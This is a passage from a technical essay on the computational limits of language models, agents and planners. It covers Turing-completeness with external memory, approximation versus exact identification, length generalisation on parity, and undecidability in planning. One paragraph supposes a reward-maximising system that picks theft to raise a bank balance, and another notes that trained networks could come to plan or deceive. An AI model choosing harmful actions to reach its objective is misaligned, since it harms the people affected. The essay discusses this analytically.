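steps, because information travels only leftwards round the ring. To reach the square on its right, a marker has to go almost all the way round. The rules look at only two symbols at a time, so they need several markers moving at different speeds to detect that it has arrived. With 1,000 symbols, a move to the left takes 2,000 steps and a move to the right about 998 million.

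Schuurmans and colleagues applied this to U15,2, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. They obtained 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules append two symbols. They put the rules in a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked the model's output for every rule, always taking the most probable token. The rules cover every pair of symbols that can come up in the simulation, so this finite check covers computations of any length, provided that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

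Schuurmans and colleagues describe this as universal computation by an unaided language model. That is debatable, because some program still has to store the queue, move the window and put the prompt in front of each pair. Cui and colleagues count that program as a context manager. Schuurmans and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure might seem peculiar, since language models learn to predict the token directly after the window, but here the output goes to the far end of a long queue.

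Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the table to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search found a prompt that made Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct follow all of them. Anyone can download this model's weights, so the result is easier to check independently.

Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from untrained models with random weights. They left each random model unchanged and trained two other networks to find a codebook, which translates the symbols into inputs for the model and its outputs back into symbols. They found codebooks that made random models follow all 1,857 rules, as long as the models were above a minimum size that depended on the architecture. They conclude that training doesn't give a model its computational power but makes it easier to program, because people can then use ordinary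 language instead of a special codebook. However, it is hard to tell how much the random model contributes to the computation, because the networks that found the codebook were trained on the full set of rules.

Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that inherent computational limits can't be why language models fail at reasoning tasks. This doesn't follow for models as people use them, because the proof needs an unlimited queue and allows any number of steps, and a model that has to answer within one window has neither.

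### Memory that the model can read and write

A growing queue is an awkward form of memory. The earlier *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses a design closer to a normal computer, with Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B as the processor and a dictionary of named entries as the memory.

The entry op holds the next prompt, the entry i holds the head's position, and each tape square has its own entry. In each cycle, a short Python program fetches the prompt from op, inserts the symbol at the head's position and sends the result to the model. The model outputs a line of assignments, which the program carries out. Schuurmans restricted the program's text processing to pattern matching that a finite automaton could do, so that the system's computational power would not come from the program itself.

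Schuurmans used this system to simulate U15,2, with one prompt for each state. If the machine is in state A and reads a 0, for example, it should write a 0, move right and go to state B, so the model's reply must put the prompt for B into op, write "0" in the current square and add 1 to i. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts, and the model answered each correctly. Every cycle of every simulation uses one of these prompts, so by induction the whole simulation is correct as long as the model's answers stay the same and the memory doesn't run out.

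The paper doesn't explain why the model gets the 29 cases right, and another model might not. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour brittle. Some of the other models he considered failed. He also couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions, so he rewrote them all as "if, then".

The result also depends very little on abilities specific to language models. A printed table with 29 rows could replace Flan-U-PaLM, and the system would still be universal. The unlimited memory makes the system more powerful than a finite automaton. Schuurmans and colleagues later wrote that the parsing program weakened the result because it did part of the computation, and they designed the Lag-system version to work without that program.

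### Agents with a decision model and an execution model

Qiao and colleagues, who proved limits on what a single transformer can do, show that an agent can escape them. Their agent has a memory M, a decision model, an execution model and four simple tools. It works as follows:

1. The input goes into M.
2. The decision model reads M and outputs a decision.
3. One tool checks whether this decision means "stop". If it does, another tool extracts the answer from M, and the agent finishes.
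4. Otherwise, a third tool combines M and the decision into a prompt, and the execution model processes it.
5. The fourth tool writes the result into M, and the agent returns to step 2.

Qiao and colleagues prove that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that gives the same output on every input for which the machine halts. Each cycle carries out one step of the machine, so the agent makes at most t + 1 decisions if the machine halts after t steps. The models have finite precision and a constant number of layers, and their width is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of tape symbols. The tools run in time proportional to the length of their input and are the same for every Turing machine, so the two models must contain the rules of the particular machine. A single agent that simulates a universal Turing machine can run every program.

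The definition requires the decision model to read all of M, however long M gets. A product with a fixed context window would need another tool to select the relevant part.

Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model had to answer in one response, though it could reason in text first. In the agent, the decision model chose the next operation, the execution model calculated it, and a tool replaced that part of the expression with the result. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on mistakes.

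With 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agent sometimes did no better, or did worse. For GLM4.5-air over all 1,300 expressions, the errors were:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Invalid format or cut-off output | 11 | 90 |
| Total errors | 352 | 216 |
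| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |

The experiment supports the practical advice to split long calculations into small steps, but it can't test the theorem, which is about inputs of unlimited length. An expression with 30 operators fits easily into the context window of any of these models. The agent also makes about 60 calls for such an expression, while the single model makes one, so some of the agent's advantage may come from doing more computation. More calls also create more chances to fail. If errors are independent, each of the 60 calls must be right about 99.8% of the time for the agent to get nine out of ten expressions right.

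### Code-running tools and the agent products of 2026

The simplest way to make a system Turing-complete is to give it a tool that runs code. Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can execute Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is. Even with a model that can only copy a program from the user's message into the tool, the system could compute everything that Python can. The context window doesn't limit the length of the program, because a short program can load a longer one from a file.

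Commercial agents combine features that would put them in different computational classes on their own. The coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) have a command, /compact or /compress, that replaces earlier text with a summary. A chatbot with this feature and no other memory would be at most a finite automaton. Letting it search a fixed collection of documents wouldn't change that, because it couldn't write to the collection.

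Coding agents can also edit files and run commands, and either ability makes them Turing-complete if we ignore limits on disk space and running time. The summaries don't change this, since an agent can save whatever it needs in a file before the manager compresses the text. For example, an agent could check whether two long strings are equal by storing them in two files and running a standard comparison program.

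A customer who gives an agent access to a command line changes the agent's computational class without changing the model's weights. Testing the model without its tools can therefore greatly underestimate what the deployed system can compute.

### A halting model in an endless loop

A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token, so an operator can guarantee that each call finishes by limiting the number of tokens. The program around the model may still call it forever. For example, the main loop in Schuurmans's Python program begins with "while True" and ends only when the variable op contains the word "halt".

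A simple example is U15,2 started in state A on a tape of all 0s. After 6 calls to the model, there are 1s on squares 1 and −1. After 20 calls there are also 1s on squares 3 and −3, and after 42 on squares 5 and −5. The head keeps moving between the ends of the pattern and adds another 1 each time it reaches one. The machine halts only if it reads a 1 in state J, and it never enters state J. Every call ends and every answer is correct, but the loop runs forever and uses more and more memory.

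Some researchers want to build AI models that are guaranteed to halt. In an agent, such a guarantee would cover each call to the model but not the loop that makes the calls.

The context manager determines whether anyone can tell in advance that the loop will end. A summarising system that has read all its input has finitely many possible states, as does a queue of fixed length. If decoding is deterministic, halting is therefore decidable for both, as it is for any isolated machine with fixed memory. When the queue can grow, or the model can write to unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the loop will end.

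## Approximating a function versus identifying it

A network approximates a function when its outputs stay close to the function's on a bounded set of inputs. Identifying the function is harder because it requires a rule that equals the function on every input. Parity, for example, is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. An automaton with two states can compute it for strings of any length. A network can match the automaton on every string of up to 20 bits and still be wrong on strings of 21 bits.

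### The universal approximation theorem

The claim that neural networks can compute anything usually rests on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved around 1990. Take any continuous function f, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any error ε greater than 0. There is then a feedforward network g with a single hidden layer such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

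The function, the set and the error are chosen before the network, and a larger set or a smaller error may need more neurons. The theorem doesn't provide one network that works for every set.

For parity, we can write down such a network by hand. Let s be the number of 1s in the string, and draw a zigzag line that is 0 at every even s and 1 at every odd s. If r(z) stands for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the network

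g(s) = r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2) − … − 2r(s − 19)

follows the zigzag exactly from s = 0 to s = 20. It has 20 hidden neurons, one for each r, and each of them adds up all the bits. For three 1s it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for four 1s it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0.

This network is right on all 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 bits. But the line has its last bend at s = 19 and keeps falling after that. Suppose we connect a 21st input in the same way as the others and count any output below 1/2 as "even". A string of twenty-one 1s gives g = −1, so the network wrongly classifies it as even. It still classifies every other string of length 21 correctly. At length 40 it gets a quarter of all strings wrong, and for very long strings about half, which is no better than guessing. Adding neurons increases the length at which the network first fails, but it still fails on longer strings.

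The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside K, so it gives no reason to expect anything better at length 21. It also guarantees only closeness, although for a yes-or-no question, rounding gives the exact answer whenever the error is below 1/2. The theorem says only that the network exists, and training might never find it. A low average error on some examples is weaker than the theorem's bound, which holds for every x in K.

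Testing on short strings can't determine the answers for longer ones. There are 2^2,097,152 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the strings of length 21, and all are compatible with perfect answers up to length 20. To conclude anything about longer strings, we have to assume something about the rule.

### Identification in the limit

In 1967, Mark Gold defined what it means to learn a function exactly from examples. A learner sees the examples one at a time and, after each, outputs a program as its current guess. It identifies the function in the limit if, from some point on, it keeps outputting the same program and that program is correct on every input. It identifies a class of functions if it does this for every function in the class. Case's *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* gives a formal definition that requires the learner to be a computable procedure.

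Gold's basic method is identification by enumeration. The learner has a list of programs and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the examples so far. Suppose the list begins:

1. always answer 0
2. answer with the last bit
3. answer with the parity up to length 20, and with 0 for longer strings
4. answer with the parity

The examples arrive in order of length, starting with the empty string, and in numerical order within each length. The string 1 rules out program 1, and the string 10 rules out program 2. Program 3 then fits every example until the string of twenty 0s followed by a 1, which comes after more than two million others. The learner then guesses program 4 and never changes its guess again.

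The method works on any list of programs that all compute total functions, as long as at least one of them is correct. Each wrong program ahead of the first correct one gives a wrong answer somewhere, so the learner eventually drops it. Such a list exists for the primitive recursive functions, which are the functions computable using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. They include parity, addition and nearly all of everyday arithmetic.

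However, the learner can never determine whether it has finished. Program 3 matched two million examples before it failed, and no finite number of examples can rule out a similar failure for program 4.

### Candidate programs that never halt

Enumeration fails for the class of all total computable functions. The diagonal argument about languages in which every program stops shows that no algorithm can list programs for exactly these functions. The learner could use a list of all programs instead, but some of them never halt on some inputs. If the learner tests such a program on an example, it may wait forever, and no algorithm can always determine whether the program will halt.

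A time limit doesn't help. Suppose that after n examples the learner allows each program n steps per example. If it keeps programs that haven't produced an output in time, it can get stuck on one that never produces an output and so never contradicts an example. If it drops them, it may keep dropping a correct program whose running time grows faster than the limit.

No other method works either, as Case reports. A standard proof assumes that some learner identifies every total computable function, and then builds a function f, with values 0 and 1, on which it fails:

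- Suppose we have fixed the first few values of f, and the learner's guess after seeing them is p.
- We could continue these values with 0s forever or with 1s forever. Both continuations are computable but they are different functions, so the learner must eventually guess a different program for at least one of them.
- We run the learner on longer and longer pieces of both continuations until its guess changes. That piece becomes the next part of f, and we start again from there.

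Every search ends, so f is total and computable. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on f, so it doesn't identify f.

When candidate programs may be undefined, a learner can identify some classes of functions only if it may guess programs that contradict examples it has already seen, although a ban on such guesses seems sensible. Case credits this result to Wiehagen. In one such class, every function has finitely many values, and the largest value is the number of a program that computes the function. A learner that always guesses the largest value so far identifies the whole class, although its early guesses may contradict the examples. Case proves that no learner can identify this class under the ban, even if its guesses may be undefined on examples it has seen.

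### How long the examples have to be

A learner can determine when to stop if it is given a limit on the rule's size. Suppose the rule is a finite automaton with at most 11 states. If two automata with m and n states compute different functions, they disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols, which is 20 here. The two million examples cover every string up to length 20, so they leave only one possible function and determine the answer for every length, although they proved nothing about length 21 without the limit. Program 3 is ruled out because an automaton for it needs 41 states.

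Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, looked for a similar bound for transformers. They worked with C-RASP, a small programming language in which each program corresponds to a transformer. C-RASP programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare the counts. They proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs that nest their counts only two deep.

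Their proof turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program. The program accepts some string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it doesn't. If we could calculate a sufficient training length, we could try all strings up to that length and check whether the program ever differs from one that always rejects. That would tell us whether the equation has a solution, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for every such equation.

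The result is better for fixed-precision transformers, the kind people run. Yang and colleagues proved that every string up to a length exponential in the size of the program is always enough, and that in the worst case at least one string of exponential length is necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also gives computable bounds for multi-layer fixed-precision transformers. These learners remain theoretical, because nobody could collect every string up to such a length. Yang and colleagues point out that the learners assume complete data and a perfect search through the candidates, so ordinary training has a harder task.

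### What an architecture can express and what training finds

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with other networks, including an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). They trained the networks on the parity of strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 40 bits. Some training examples gave only the final parity. Others gave the running parity after each bit, either next to that bit or in a chain of thought that started after the whole string.

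| Network | Examples show | Examples needed for lengths up to 20 | Score at length 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | final parity | did not learn | 0.00 |
| Transformer | chain of thought | 744 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | parity next to each bit | about 2,000 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | final parity | 64 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | chain of thought | about 13,400 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | parity next to each bit | 2 | 1.00 |

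A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The number of examples is the smallest at which at least one of 15 training runs succeeded.

With a chain of thought, the transformer learned the training lengths from 744 examples, but at length 40 it did no better than chance. The LSTM behaved as if it had learned the two-state automaton, and two examples were enough when the running parity was given next to each bit. It failed with the chain of thought, probably because it had to store the whole string before writing the first running parity. Length generalisation (correct answers on inputs longer than those in training) therefore depends on the form of the examples as well as the architecture.

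Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether the networks reuse what they learn at one length for other lengths. For addition modulo 5, they added up the numbers of examples that separate models needed for each length up to 10, and divided the total by the number that a single model needed for all those lengths. For transformers with a chain of thought the ratio was 0.28, so the single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined. The transformers seem to have learned a separate method for each length. For recurrent networks the ratio was far above 1, except with a chain of thought.

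A network may also fail to learn a rule that its architecture can express. A transformer could in principle compute parity at length 8 with the zigzag described above, since attention can average the bits and a feedforward layer can apply the zigzag. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained a four-layer transformer on 65,536 examples of this length, and its accuracy was only 49.7 to 59.1% even on the training examples. They conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation. Ebrahimi's six-layer transformer, however, learned parity up to length 10 from 549 final answers.

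One explanation is that parity is extremely sensitive to its input. Flipping any bit of a 101-bit string changes its parity, whereas on average only about 8 of the bits would change the majority (whether there are more 1s than 0s) if flipped alone. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that for such sensitive functions, the parameter settings that work are isolated and sharp, so a small change ruins the result. Qiao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, random training almost never produces a transformer that is right at every length, and their theorem also applies to sensitive functions.

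Altabaa and colleagues also trained transformers with 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding on inputs of size 8 to 32, and tested them on sizes up to 256. Some models solved majority at every size, but none solved parity or binary addition. This fits C-RASP, which can express majority but not parity. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) had linked C-RASP to an idealised form of training that is close to Gold's enumeration, because it always picks the simplest transformer that fits all the examples so far. C-RASP predicted length generalisation best of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared, with 13 of 16 tasks right. It wrongly classed as hard one task that requires looking up an earlier symbol, which some transformers learned.

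Other recent experiments have had similar results:

- *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) trained models on strings of up to 50 or 256 symbols. On longer strings, accuracy stayed above 96% for majority tasks, but the parity models did not generalise.
- In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), models trained up to length 41 averaged 88.5% on majority at length 411. This is far better than guessing, but a model with the exact rule would get 100%.
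- The six architectures in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) all reached 100% on additions of one to eight digits, and accuracy fell for longer numbers. On parity, models with perfect accuracy at the training length differed at greater lengths.

Some training methods help models generalise better to longer problems. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), training on short problems gave nearly perfect accuracy at much greater lengths for one family of tasks, but for a harder family it increased the length the model could handle only by a constant factor. For the harder family, the researchers repeatedly doubled the problem length and trained the model on its own answers, and each round extended the range further. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that longer training improved length generalisation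 in addition and multiplication.

Large language models can also solve much larger problems when they reason in text first. GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks at sizes up to 128, including parity but not binary addition.

### Average error and the worst case

A small average error doesn't limit the worst case. At length 21, the hand-made parity network is wrong on one string in 2,097,152, and a random test of 10,000 strings would miss that string more than 99% of the time. If the string is a row of status flags in a control system, with a 1 for each working sensor, the network fails when every sensor is working, which is the normal state. The average error depends on how often each input occurs in the test, and those frequencies may be quite different in deployment, especially if someone is looking for a string that makes the network fail.

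*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) therefore proposes a different measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest problem size up to which a model solves every problem. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, had a horizon of 4 bits for parity when it answered without reasoning or tools, because it got the 5-bit string 11000 wrong. For multiplication its horizon was 126, and its first error was 127 × 82.

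Models with the same average accuracy can have different horizons. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. Sato argues that people using models in safety-critical settings should be cautious beyond the horizon and shouldn't treat problems within it as entirely safe, since the result depends on the prompt. Across five prompts, the larger model's horizon ranged from 40 to 45.

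Exhaustive testing also soon becomes impossible. There are about two million bit strings of up to 20 bits but more than two trillion of up to 40. A short proof shows that the two-state automaton is correct for strings of every length. The automaton starts in the state "even", which is correct for the empty string. If its state is correct after some number of bits, it is still correct after the next one, because the automaton changes state exactly when that bit is a 1. By induction, its state is always correct, and the automaton always finishes because it takes one step per bit.

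The practical advantage of an identified rule is that we can check it as a program against a definition of what it should compute, instead of inferring its behaviour from examples. We can do this regardless of how somebody found the rule. If a language model writes a ten-line parity program, we can check those ten lines even if we can't check the model. The advantage disappears if nobody can define the right answer precisely, as with a request to be helpful. Even with a precise definition, there may be no general method for checking complicated programs.

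### Is deep learning "just" function approximation?

Some people call deep learning just function approximation, and argue that talk of growing artificial minds makes it seem more mysterious than it is. Training adjusts parameters so that outputs fit examples, and this doesn't require the network to find a general rule. The transformers that needed separate methods for different lengths are good evidence for this view.

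This distinction can also help people see where a danger comes from. DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games adapted an older method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. It replaced the table with a network, which could estimate values for screens it had never seen. Suppose someone builds a similar system to estimate how actions affect a bank balance, and lets it search for the best action. If theft raises the balance, the system will tend to choose theft, even if the network approximates its target function perfectly. The fault is then in the choice of function, and explaining it doesn't require a hidden agent inside the network.

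The main objection to saying that a network "just" approximates a function is that this description doesn't rule out any kind of program that always halts. Every such program computes a function, including one that plans or deceives. The zigzag network and the two-state automaton both match parity up to length 20, so calling them approximations of parity doesn't tell us which one will fail at length 21. To find out, we need to know how they calculate their answers. If looking several moves ahead is the best way to predict good chess moves, training may well produce a network that does some kind of search.

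Some evidence suggests that models move from memorised answers towards rules. Sato compared Qwen2.5's accuracy on each product with how often the numbers appeared in a large collection of web text. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. The mistakes changed too. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29, which has the right last digit and looks like a carrying error. This evidence is only indirect, but it is hard to explain if the model had simply memorised a table.

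The first view is right that a single pass through a network is an approximation fitted to data. But the system around the network can be much more powerful, since Schuurmans's language model could simulate a universal Turing machine when given a loop and external memory. Whether a particular network has found a rule or only fits its examples is a separate question, and the parity experiments show that two networks with the same training score can differ in this respect.

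## How a planner can search forever and keep demanding resources

A planner's designers supply its rules as a description of the world, so it doesn't have to learn them from examples. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. Whether the search is guaranteed to end depends on what the description is allowed to contain.

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) analyses the simplest kind of planning description. The description consists of a list of yes-or-no facts, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state specifies which facts are true. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to have any effect, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

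One of Bylander's examples has three blocks. C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The preconditions for moving C from A to the table are that C is on A and nothing is on C. The move makes "C is on the table" and "nothing is on A" true, and "C is on A" false. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

This problem has twelve facts, so it has 2^12 = 4,096 states, although only 13 of them are physically possible arrangements of the blocks. In general, n facts give 2^n states. If a plan visits the same state twice, we can cut out everything between the two visits, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2^n actions. A planner that has tried all sequences up to that length without finding a plan can stop and report that none exists.

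The search may still take far too long. Suppose 60 facts represent the digits of a binary counter, the only useful action at each step is to add 1, and the goal is to turn 60 zeros into 60 ones. The shortest plan has 2^60 − 1 actions, which would take 36 years to carry out at a billion actions per second.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means an algorithm can do it with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved within such a limit. His algorithm saves memory by splitting plans at a midpoint. To check whether a plan of at most N actions leads from state S to state T, it tries every state M as the midpoint and checks whether a plan of at most N/2 actions leads from S to M and another from M to T. It makes each of those checks by halving again. With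 100 facts there are 100 levels of halving, and a few kilobytes can hold the states being considered. But the algorithm may have to try 2^100 midpoints at every level.

Bylander proved that planning is as hard as any problem in this class by translating Turing machines with a limited tape into planning problems. He described each machine with facts such as "square 5 holds a 1" and "the head is on square 5 in state 2", so a finite list of facts could describe only a finite tape. If a description allows unlimited storage of any kind, the search may no longer be guaranteed to end.

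### Problems with unlimited states, tasks or beliefs

A function symbol builds new names from old ones. A planning language with the name 0 and the function "next" can form the names 0, next(0), next(next(0)) and so on. Suppose a robot starts on square 0, its only action moves it from any square x to next(x), and its goal is to reach a square called home, which is not in this sequence. A planner that searches forwards finds a new state at every step and never finishes.

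Programmers could add a check for this case, because no action ever leads to home. But *When is Planning Decidable?*, by Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, proves that no set of checks can cover every case. For planning problems with facts and actions like Bylander's, it shows that whether a plan exists is decidable if and only if the language has finitely many names for objects. With infinitely many, the question is only semi-decidable, even if each action has at most one precondition and no action makes a fact false. An action that makes A true when B is true works like the rule "A if B" in a logic program, and such programs can carry out any computation.

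David Chapman's proof that planning is undecidable used an infinite initial state, and in 1987 he left open whether a finite one would make planning decidable. Erol and colleagues showed that planning remains undecidable with a finite initial state if the language has infinitely many names.

A planner may search forever even when the world has a finite number of states. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the planner breaks a task into smaller tasks, using methods that its designers supply. Suppose the method for "get a permit" is to fill in a form, get a permit for the form, and file the form. The planner can apply this method to its own second step again and again, and each time it adds another form to file later, so the list of unfinished tasks can grow forever. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1996 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary HTN problem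 has a plan.

The difficulty arises partly because every action must come from a method. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* lets the planner insert other actions as well, and derives an upper limit on the length of the shortest solution, which makes plan existence decidable. But designers can then no longer use methods to forbid every plan they didn't foresee.

Uncertainty can also make a small problem infinite. Suppose a robot without sensors pushes a door that opens half the time. The chance that the door is still closed is 1/2 after one push, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. The door has only two states, but the planner may have to consider infinitely many probabilities. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in a 2003 paper that for problems with partial observation and no limit on the number of actions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some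 plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. A limit of 20 actions would leave finitely many plans to check.

### A counter machine as a planning problem

Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that numeric variables make planning undecidable, even if actions can only add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2012), in *Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*, explain that his proof turns abacus programs into planning problems. An abacus program has a fixed number of counters, each holding 0, 1, 2 or any larger whole number. Here is an example with two counters, a and b:

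1. If a is 0, halt. Otherwise subtract 1 from a and go to instruction 2.
2. If a is 0, go to instruction 3. Otherwise subtract 1 from a and go to instruction 1.
3. Add 1 to b and go to instruction 3.

The program halts if a starts as an even number. If a is odd, it reaches instruction 3 and adds to b forever.

To turn this into a planning problem, we use two numeric variables for the counters and four yes-or-no facts. Three facts, at-1, at-2 and at-3, record the current instruction, and the fourth, halted, is the goal. Each instruction becomes one action for each case:

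| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1-zero | at-1, a = 0 | at-1 false, halted true |
| 1-subtract | at-1, a > 0 | at-1 false, at-2 true, a falls by 1 |
| 2-zero | at-2, a = 0 | at-2 false, at-3 true |
| 2-subtract | at-2, a > 0 | at-2 false, at-1 true, a falls by 1 |
| 3-add | at-3 | b rises by 1 |

In the initial state, at-1 is true, b is 0 and a holds the input. Until the machine halts, only one action is possible at each step, so the planner can only run the program. If a is 4, the plan is 1-subtract, 2-subtract, 1-subtract, 2-subtract, 1-zero. If a is 3, the planner reaches at-3 after four actions and then goes through b = 1, b = 2, b = 3 and so on, never returning to an earlier state.

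The same construction turns any abacus program into a planning problem that has a plan exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could decide whether each of these problems has a plan could therefore decide whether any given abacus program halts.

Marvin Minsky showed that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Two stacks can replace the tape, and each stack can be stored as a number, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's network. With a third number for working space, the machine has three values to track, x, y and z. It can store them all in one counter as the single number 2^x × 3^y × 5^z, and use the other counter for arithmetic. For example, the values 2, 1 and 0 become 12. To add 1 to the second value, the machine multiplies 12 by 3 by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the first counter and adding 3 to the other, until the first is empty and the other holds 36. This is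 very slow, but the theorem sets no limit on time.

Helmert's method needs more facts for longer programs. Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023) showed in *Planning over Integers* that two numeric variables and one variable with a finite set of values are enough to make planning undecidable. They used the rule from the Collatz conjecture, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1.

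Their encoding needs only comparisons with constants and additions of constants. To apply the rule to 3, the planner subtracts 2 from x and adds 1 to a buffer, as many times as x allows. This leaves 1 in the buffer and 1 in x, and the 1 in x shows that the number was odd. The planner then adds 2 to x, adds 6 for each unit in the buffer, and adds 1, which gives 10. The goal is to reach 1. Starting from 3, the plan goes through 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1, and it takes 60 actions.

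No one knows whether every starting number reaches 1. John Conway proved in 1987 that no algorithm can decide which starting numbers reach 1 under another rule of the same general type. Gnad and colleagues' encoding turns his theorem into one about planning.

The problem becomes decidable if we remove the extra variable and keep only the two numeric ones, according to Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*. Their algorithm stores whole series of states instead of single states. For example, if an action adds 1 to y and nothing prevents the planner from repeating it, the algorithm stores the starting point, the step size and the fact that the series has no end, instead of generating (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on one at a time. They prove that the search over these series always finishes. An infinite number of states therefore doesn't always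 make the search endless, because some infinite sets have short descriptions.

Counters can also appear in planning problems without obvious numbers. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) encodes a two-counter machine in a planning problem about what agents know, using the length of a chain of possible worlds to represent a number. *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014) does something similar for a planner that combines web services. The services can create new objects, and each new object can stand for the next whole number.

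### Searching without an answer

A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. We can build a complete planner for any of the abacus problems by having it try all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on. But when there is no plan, as with a = 3, the planner may search forever without reporting that none exists.

*Message-Based Web Service Composition* doesn't regard this as a critical problem in practice, since most planning tools are "by nature semi-decision procedures". That is reasonable for someone who wants a delivery route and can give up after an hour, but less reassuring for someone who needs the planner to show that no sequence of actions leads to an accident. In some cases, such as the robot that can't reach home, a cleverer planner could still prove that no plan exists.

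The amount of memory a planner needs depends on how it searches. Breadth-first search examines all states one action away from the start, then all those two actions away, and so on, and keeps them in memory. With ten possible actions at every point, a search to depth ten generates

1 + 10 + 10^2 + … + 10^10 = 11,111,111,111 nodes.

At one kilobyte each, the nodes take up about 11 terabytes. A computer that generates a million nodes a second would produce that many in about three hours, so it would probably run out of memory long before its user gave up waiting. Searching one level deeper takes 111 terabytes, and two levels deeper takes more than a petabyte.

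If many nodes represent the same state, the planner can store that state just once. In the blocks example, a planner that does this never stores more than 13 states, however deep it searches. This doesn't help with the abacus program, where every pass through instruction 3 produces a new state.

Iterative deepening uses much less memory. It searches to depth one, discards the results, searches to depth two, and so on, storing only the path it is currently exploring. For ten actions and depth ten, that path takes up about 11 kilobytes. The repeated work raises the total number of nodes by only 11%, from 11.1 billion to 12.3 billion. If no plan exists, this search can also run forever, but its memory use grows slowly.

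The runaway planner that worried Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could therefore be a breadth-first search in an infinite state space. Iterative deepening would avoid that search's growth in memory use, but not its growth in running time.

### Plans that never finish

A planner can also finish quickly but produce a plan that never ends, if the plan contains loops. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a truck that loads an object at one place, drives to another, unloads it and drives back, for as long as any objects remain. Planning researchers like such plans because the same short plan works for five objects or five million. They also call loops in plans "inherently unsafe", because no general method can determine when a loop will end and achieve its goal.

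A planner that searches forever uses up computing time and perhaps memory, while a plan that runs forever can use up fuel, money or anything else its actions consume. A time limit on the search won't stop a truck that is already driving back and forth, so the plan's execution needs its own limit or a proof that it will end.

The truck's loop is progressive, because each pass leaves one fewer object at the first place. A robot with a slippery gripper may need a different kind of loop, which repeats "pick up the block" until it works. If each attempt succeeds independently half the time, the robot needs two attempts on average. If the gripper is broken, the robot will try forever. The truck's loop can also run forever if somebody keeps delivering new objects, so the proof that it ends applies only if the model of the world is accurate.

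For some plans, an algorithm can work out the exact conditions under which they end. Srivastava and colleagues do this for abacus programs in which no two loops share a step. The program with counters a and b belongs to this class because instructions 1 and 2 form one loop and instruction 3 forms another. It halts if and only if a starts as an even number.

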